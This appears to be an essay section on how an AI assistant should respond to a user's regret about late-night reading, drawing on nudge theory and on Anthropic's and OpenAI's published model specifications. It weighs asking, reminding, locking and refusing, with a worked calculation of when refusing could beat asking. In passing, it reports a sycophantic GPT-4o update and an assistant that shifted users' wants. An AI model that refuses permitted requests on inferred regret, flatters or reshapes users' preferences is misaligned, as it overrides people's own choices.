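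Robert Sugden, who co-wrote the criticism of the "inner rational agent", rejects the planner's point of view altogether. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he objects that economists who recommend nudges write as though they were advising a benevolent ruler whom nobody has appointed. He asks instead what arrangements people could agree on among themselves. He thinks they have reason to want opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent. In his view, a person can treat their past and future choices as their own without approving of them all.

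If Sugden is right, the reader can sincerely regret reading so late without wishing that anyone had stopped them. Only a wish to have been stopped gives an assistant any reason to intervene, and people who want to be stopped can say so. In the phone experiment, most participants who could set limits did so, which suggests that many people want some restraint, though these participants chose it themselves.

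An assistant also differs from a government planner in that its user can appoint it and decide what its job includes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that because a person's preferences change and conflict, developers should align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, using standards negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. Human assistants give us some idea of what these standards might be. A secretary should not hide an employer's novel. But if the employer has said "don't let me take calls before noon", a secretary who puts every morning call through without comment is doing the job badly.

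### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

Two of the largest AI companies have published positions on these questions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. Claude should look beyond the literal request to the goals behind it. It should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives while giving weight to their long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". If it disagrees with how someone wants something done, it can voice its concerns but should then respect their wishes. It should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

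OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the new Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

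The new Spec also considers a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, or see that a harder choice better serves their deeper commitments, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI's model, GPT, can raise such considerations and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's reason is that a model that privately decides what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. In Mowshowitz's summary, the AI should warn people when they are being foolish but let them go ahead.

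Under either policy, an assistant could mention the late-night reader's earlier complaints and then open the chapter. The policies differ more in what they treat as good for the reader. OpenAI's passage on regret considers how the user would respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think, which is close to Thaler and Sunstein's test. Anthropic also has Claude draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life, under which flattery and enabling unhealthy patterns are corrosive and moralising is disrespectful. That gives Claude some grounds for concern about a user who sees no problem, but also more room to misjudge them.

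The companies agree closely on reliance. Askell and colleagues accept forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to improve. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), OpenAI wants GPT to handle the same conflict by briefly explaining the trade-off, without giving an unwanted lecture, and letting the user choose whether to hand over the task or work on it together.

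Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because they improve our lives and not because we feel compelled to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. A companion app that made users feel guilty for saying goodnight would breach both standards.

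The phrase "on reflection" leaves a lot undecided because it doesn't specify when the reflection happens. Regret about indulgence can fade, so a reader might reject their reliance on a book-recommending assistant at seven in the morning but endorse it when looking back over ten years. Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers for several reasons at once, and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

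These documents also describe intentions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude, and some Claude users have regretted sending messages it wrote for them.

### Five things the assistant could do at midnight

Suppose the late-night reader has complained to the assistant about being tired on most mornings this month. At five past midnight, they ask for the next chapter. The assistant could respond in any of these ways.

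| Response | What would justify it | If the assistant has misread the regret | How the reader can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the chapter | The complaints are only about tiredness, or the reader has said tonight is an exception | It took real regret for grumbling, and the reader loses more sleep | They can stop reading, or ask for help next time |
| Ask whether they want to carry on | Repeated regret about the choice itself | It irritates them, or teaches them to feel guilty | They say yes, or turn the questions off |
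| Recall their own resolution | They stated it, and have not withdrawn it | It holds them to a plan they no longer accept | They change or delete the plan |
| Apply a limit they set earlier | They set it when not tempted, knowing how it would work | They lose an evening they wanted | They wait a few minutes, or use an emergency exit |
| Refuse | Almost nothing, for an adult with a novel | They lose the evening and their say in the matter | They can't, within the assistant |

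When the evidence is weak, the assistant should by default open the chapter the user asked for. It should not also queue up the next one, because the user didn't ask for that.

If a user has shown regret but has never said what they want done about it, the assistant can ask. The question should be short and neutral, such as "Carry on, or stop here?", rather than "Are you sure you won't regret this?", which suggests the answer. The assistant should not require a reason, because that would only encourage excuses. If the user chooses to carry on every night for a week, the question has become nagging, and the assistant should offer to stop asking.

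When the assistant recalls a resolution, it has to report it accurately. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the Spec requires GPT to distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred. If the reader said on Sunday, "I want to stop at eleven this week," the assistant can repeat it. If they only complained of feeling tired after late nights, it can truthfully say no more than that. Saying "you wanted to stop at eleven" would present its inference as their promise, and they might feel bound by it.

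Even an accurately remembered resolution may be a bad one. In Tenenbaum's example, a man with anorexic tendencies resolves to give up desserts, and an assistant that held him to this would reinforce his illness. So the reminder should come with an easy way to change the plan. It should also be weaker if the plan is old or if the reader made it while upset.

Applying a limit is the strongest response that the reader's agreement can justify. That agreement means little unless they knew what would happen at midnight, including how long they would have to wait and whether calls and messages would still get through.

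### Could refusing ever be better than asking?

Conly's argument is strongest when people ignore questions and reminders. We can see what it depends on by putting rough numbers on the options. Suppose that on some nights the reader would be better off stopping, by their own standards, and stopping is then worth 3 points to them. On other nights they have good reason to read, and a refusal costs them 5. A question costs half a point in irritation on any night. It persuades them to stop on half of the nights when they should, and on none of the others. If *p* is the chance that tonight is a night when they should stop, then, compared with simply opening the chapter:

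value of asking = 3 × 0.5 × *p* − 0.5

value of refusing = 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*)

| Chance that they should stop tonight | Asking | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.16 | −1.48 |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 2.92 |

Asking never does much harm here. Refusing does a lot of harm when the assistant is unsure, but a lot of good when it is nearly certain. On these numbers, refusing becomes the better option when the assistant is about 69% certain.

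But an assistant will rarely be nearly certain about a particular night. In the Bayesian example, five regretted mornings could make it 99% sure that the reader generally values sleep more than reading. This doesn't make it 99% sure about tonight, because it may not know that tomorrow's meeting is off or that the reader's book club meets at nine. The calculation also leaves out how people feel about being refused. If the reader's dislike of being overruled subtracts 2.5 points, even when the assistant is right, then refusing is worth only 0.42 at 99% certainty and asking is better again.

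A refusal also stops the assistant from learning. If it never opens a chapter after midnight, it will never see that the reader was glad the next morning to have finished the book, so it won't have the evidence to correct its estimate. If it asks instead, the reader can still choose to read on, and the assistant can learn from what happens. Someone who accepts Conly's argument about cigarettes could therefore still oppose giving an assistant the power to refuse, since a legislature can study what happened to millions of people before and after a ban, while the assistant has only a few weeks of messages from one reader.

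Other reasons for refusing don't depend on regret. If the reader asks for the next chapter on a screen while driving, an assistant could refuse because of the danger to other people. Refusing for that reason isn't paternalism and doesn't require a theory of what the reader values.

### When the resolution and the request conflict

A later instruction usually replaces an earlier one. If someone asks for a table by the window and then says they would prefer the garden, a good waiter seats them in the garden without asking which they truly prefer. A resolution is different because the person made it expecting to want something else later. An assistant that always followed the latest instruction would make resolutions useless, but it also couldn't always hold people to their resolutions without preventing them from changing their minds.

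In OpenAI's example of this conflict, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, a user who previously asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. GPT would breach the Spec by simply placing the order, which ignores the earlier request, or by flatly refusing, which gives that request too much weight. It should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

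This is a sensible answer for someone who has asked for help without saying how far it should go, but it would be the wrong answer for someone who has specified that. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so he can listen to the Sirens safely, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. His later request doesn't cancel the earlier one, because he foresaw it and told them how to respond. A reader who says "lock it at eleven, even if I ask you to open it" has given the same kind of instruction. If the reader says only "remind me at eleven", an assistant that responded with a lock would exceed its authority.

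The assistant could make a strict lock last for a week and then ask the reader, in the afternoon, whether to renew it. Odysseus knew that his ship would pass the Sirens within the hour, but a reader who sets a lock with no end date can't foresee what they will want months later. Each renewal would be a fresh agreement, and a plan the reader had forgotten and no longer cared about would lapse.

Anthropic wants Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock behaviour it wouldn't show by default than about instructions to be more conservative. This makes sense where Claude can't verify who is asking, as when someone falsely claims to be writing for the company that runs the app. A developer might be tempted to apply the same rule to the limits people set for themselves, which would let them tighten a restriction instantly but make it hard to loosen. Someone may want that for an hour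 at midnight, but over a year they could accumulate restrictions that they agreed to in bad moods.

The reader's reason for the exception can also help. If they say, "I've got tomorrow off," the eleven o'clock plan no longer applies, because they made it to be alert at work. On Holton's account, they can abandon it without being weak-willed. A reader who says "just one more" is giving no reason beyond those they considered when they made the plan. The assistant shouldn't ask them to justify themselves, but it can use any reason they volunteer.

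A harder case is the reader who calls almost every night a deliberate exception. If they have made 17 exceptions in 20 nights, the assistant might conclude that they have abandoned the plan, or that they need a stricter lock. Cornelißen explains that, under the Spec, preferences GPT infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same level or a higher one. So the assistant couldn't silently drop the plan because of 17 exceptions, or impose a lock because of 17 regretful mornings. It would have to show the reader the figures and let them decide. If they never reply, it can keep to the reminder they asked for until the plan expires.

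The phrase "at a higher level" could cause trouble. OpenAI ranks instructions from developers, the businesses that build products on its models, above those from users. Suppose an employer gives staff a wellness assistant with a fixed bedtime lock. The reader might be unable to remove a limit that they never set and that may serve the employer's goals. Askell and colleagues also let businesses restrict what users can change, but say users have some entitlements that a business can't override. Being able to remove a limit on one's own evenings seems like a good candidate for such an entitlement, unless the person chose the limit.

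### Consent to having one's feelings read

An assistant might detect someone's regret from messages they wrote to it, but it could also infer regret from their emails, their voice or data from a sleep tracker. Someone who lets an assistant draft their emails has not, by doing so, agreed to let it keep a record of what they feel guilty about.

The law gives only partial protection here. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice, and prohibits it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. An assistant that infers regret from typed words would normally fall outside this definition, but data protection law would still apply. Developers who want real consent will have to do more than the Act requires. For example, they could have the assistant ask,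 "Would you like me to notice when you say you regret something, and bring it up later?" and leave the feature off unless the person says yes.

OpenAI's new rules on memory would also restrict how an assistant uses what it notices. GPT shouldn't use or mention information just because it is available, and should consider whether the information may be out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience. Cornelißen gives the example of a woman who once told GPT that she was pregnant. If she asks it to draft a message to colleagues, the draft must not reveal her pregnancy. Similarly, an assistant that helps the late-night reader apologise to their manager for being late should not mention novels. It should also avoid displaying "You regretted last night's reading" on a tablet that the reader shares with their partner.

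If the reader asks why the assistant brought up their bedtime, the Spec requires a complete and accurate answer about how it used their past conversations. It also forbids GPT to claim that it has deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. A developer would need to consider what happens to the assistant's conclusions when a user deletes the messages behind them. If the reader deletes a month of complaints but the assistant keeps its conclusion that they have poor self-control, the reader has lost the evidence they could have used to challenge it.

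Guilt raises a further difficulty because it often involves somebody else. The reader's guilt about keeping their partner awake contains information about the partner's sleep, and perhaps about the couple's arguments, which the partner hasn't agreed to share. Cornelißen advises teams at work to keep other people's personal data out of an assistant's memory. For the reader, the assistant might only need to store "read in the living room after eleven", without the reason.

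The greatest danger of such a record is commercial exploitation. It shows when someone's resolve weakens and what they buy or read when it does, which an assistant could use to help them and a seller could use to exploit them. This is the strongest form of Sunstein's worry about self-interested companies. If the developer promises to use the record only for the person's benefit, the person will find that hard to check. It would be safer for the developer to keep the record separate from the systems that choose advertisements and recommendations, and to let the person inspect it and delete all of it.

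### How to test such an assistant

Researchers have started to check whether models follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that significant gaps remain. It gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, contrary to the company's specification. A sycophantic assistant would be especially bad for the late-night reader, because it would praise both the plan to sleep at eleven and the decision to ignore that plan at midnight.

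But a model could follow its rules perfectly and still not help anyone, if the rules were wrong. To learn whether it helps, researchers have to observe people using it. Allcott and colleagues tested limits on phone use this way, and Khambatta and colleagues tested recommendations based on people's ideal preferences. Neither experiment tested an assistant that reminds people of a resolution in conversation or asks whether they are making an exception.

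A suitable experiment could vary the assistant's response from night to night for the same people. With their permission, the assistant would choose at random each night whether to open the chapter without comment, ask a question, or remind them of their own plan. Whether they had stopped reading or carried on, it would ask them the next afternoon if they wished it had acted differently.

The researchers would also need a safeguard against an assistant that raised satisfaction by changing what people wanted, as Alice's did. They could have participants write down beforehand how they hoped the next month would go, and at the end show them what they had written alongside a record of what happened. After the experiment, they could switch the feature off and see who turned it back on.
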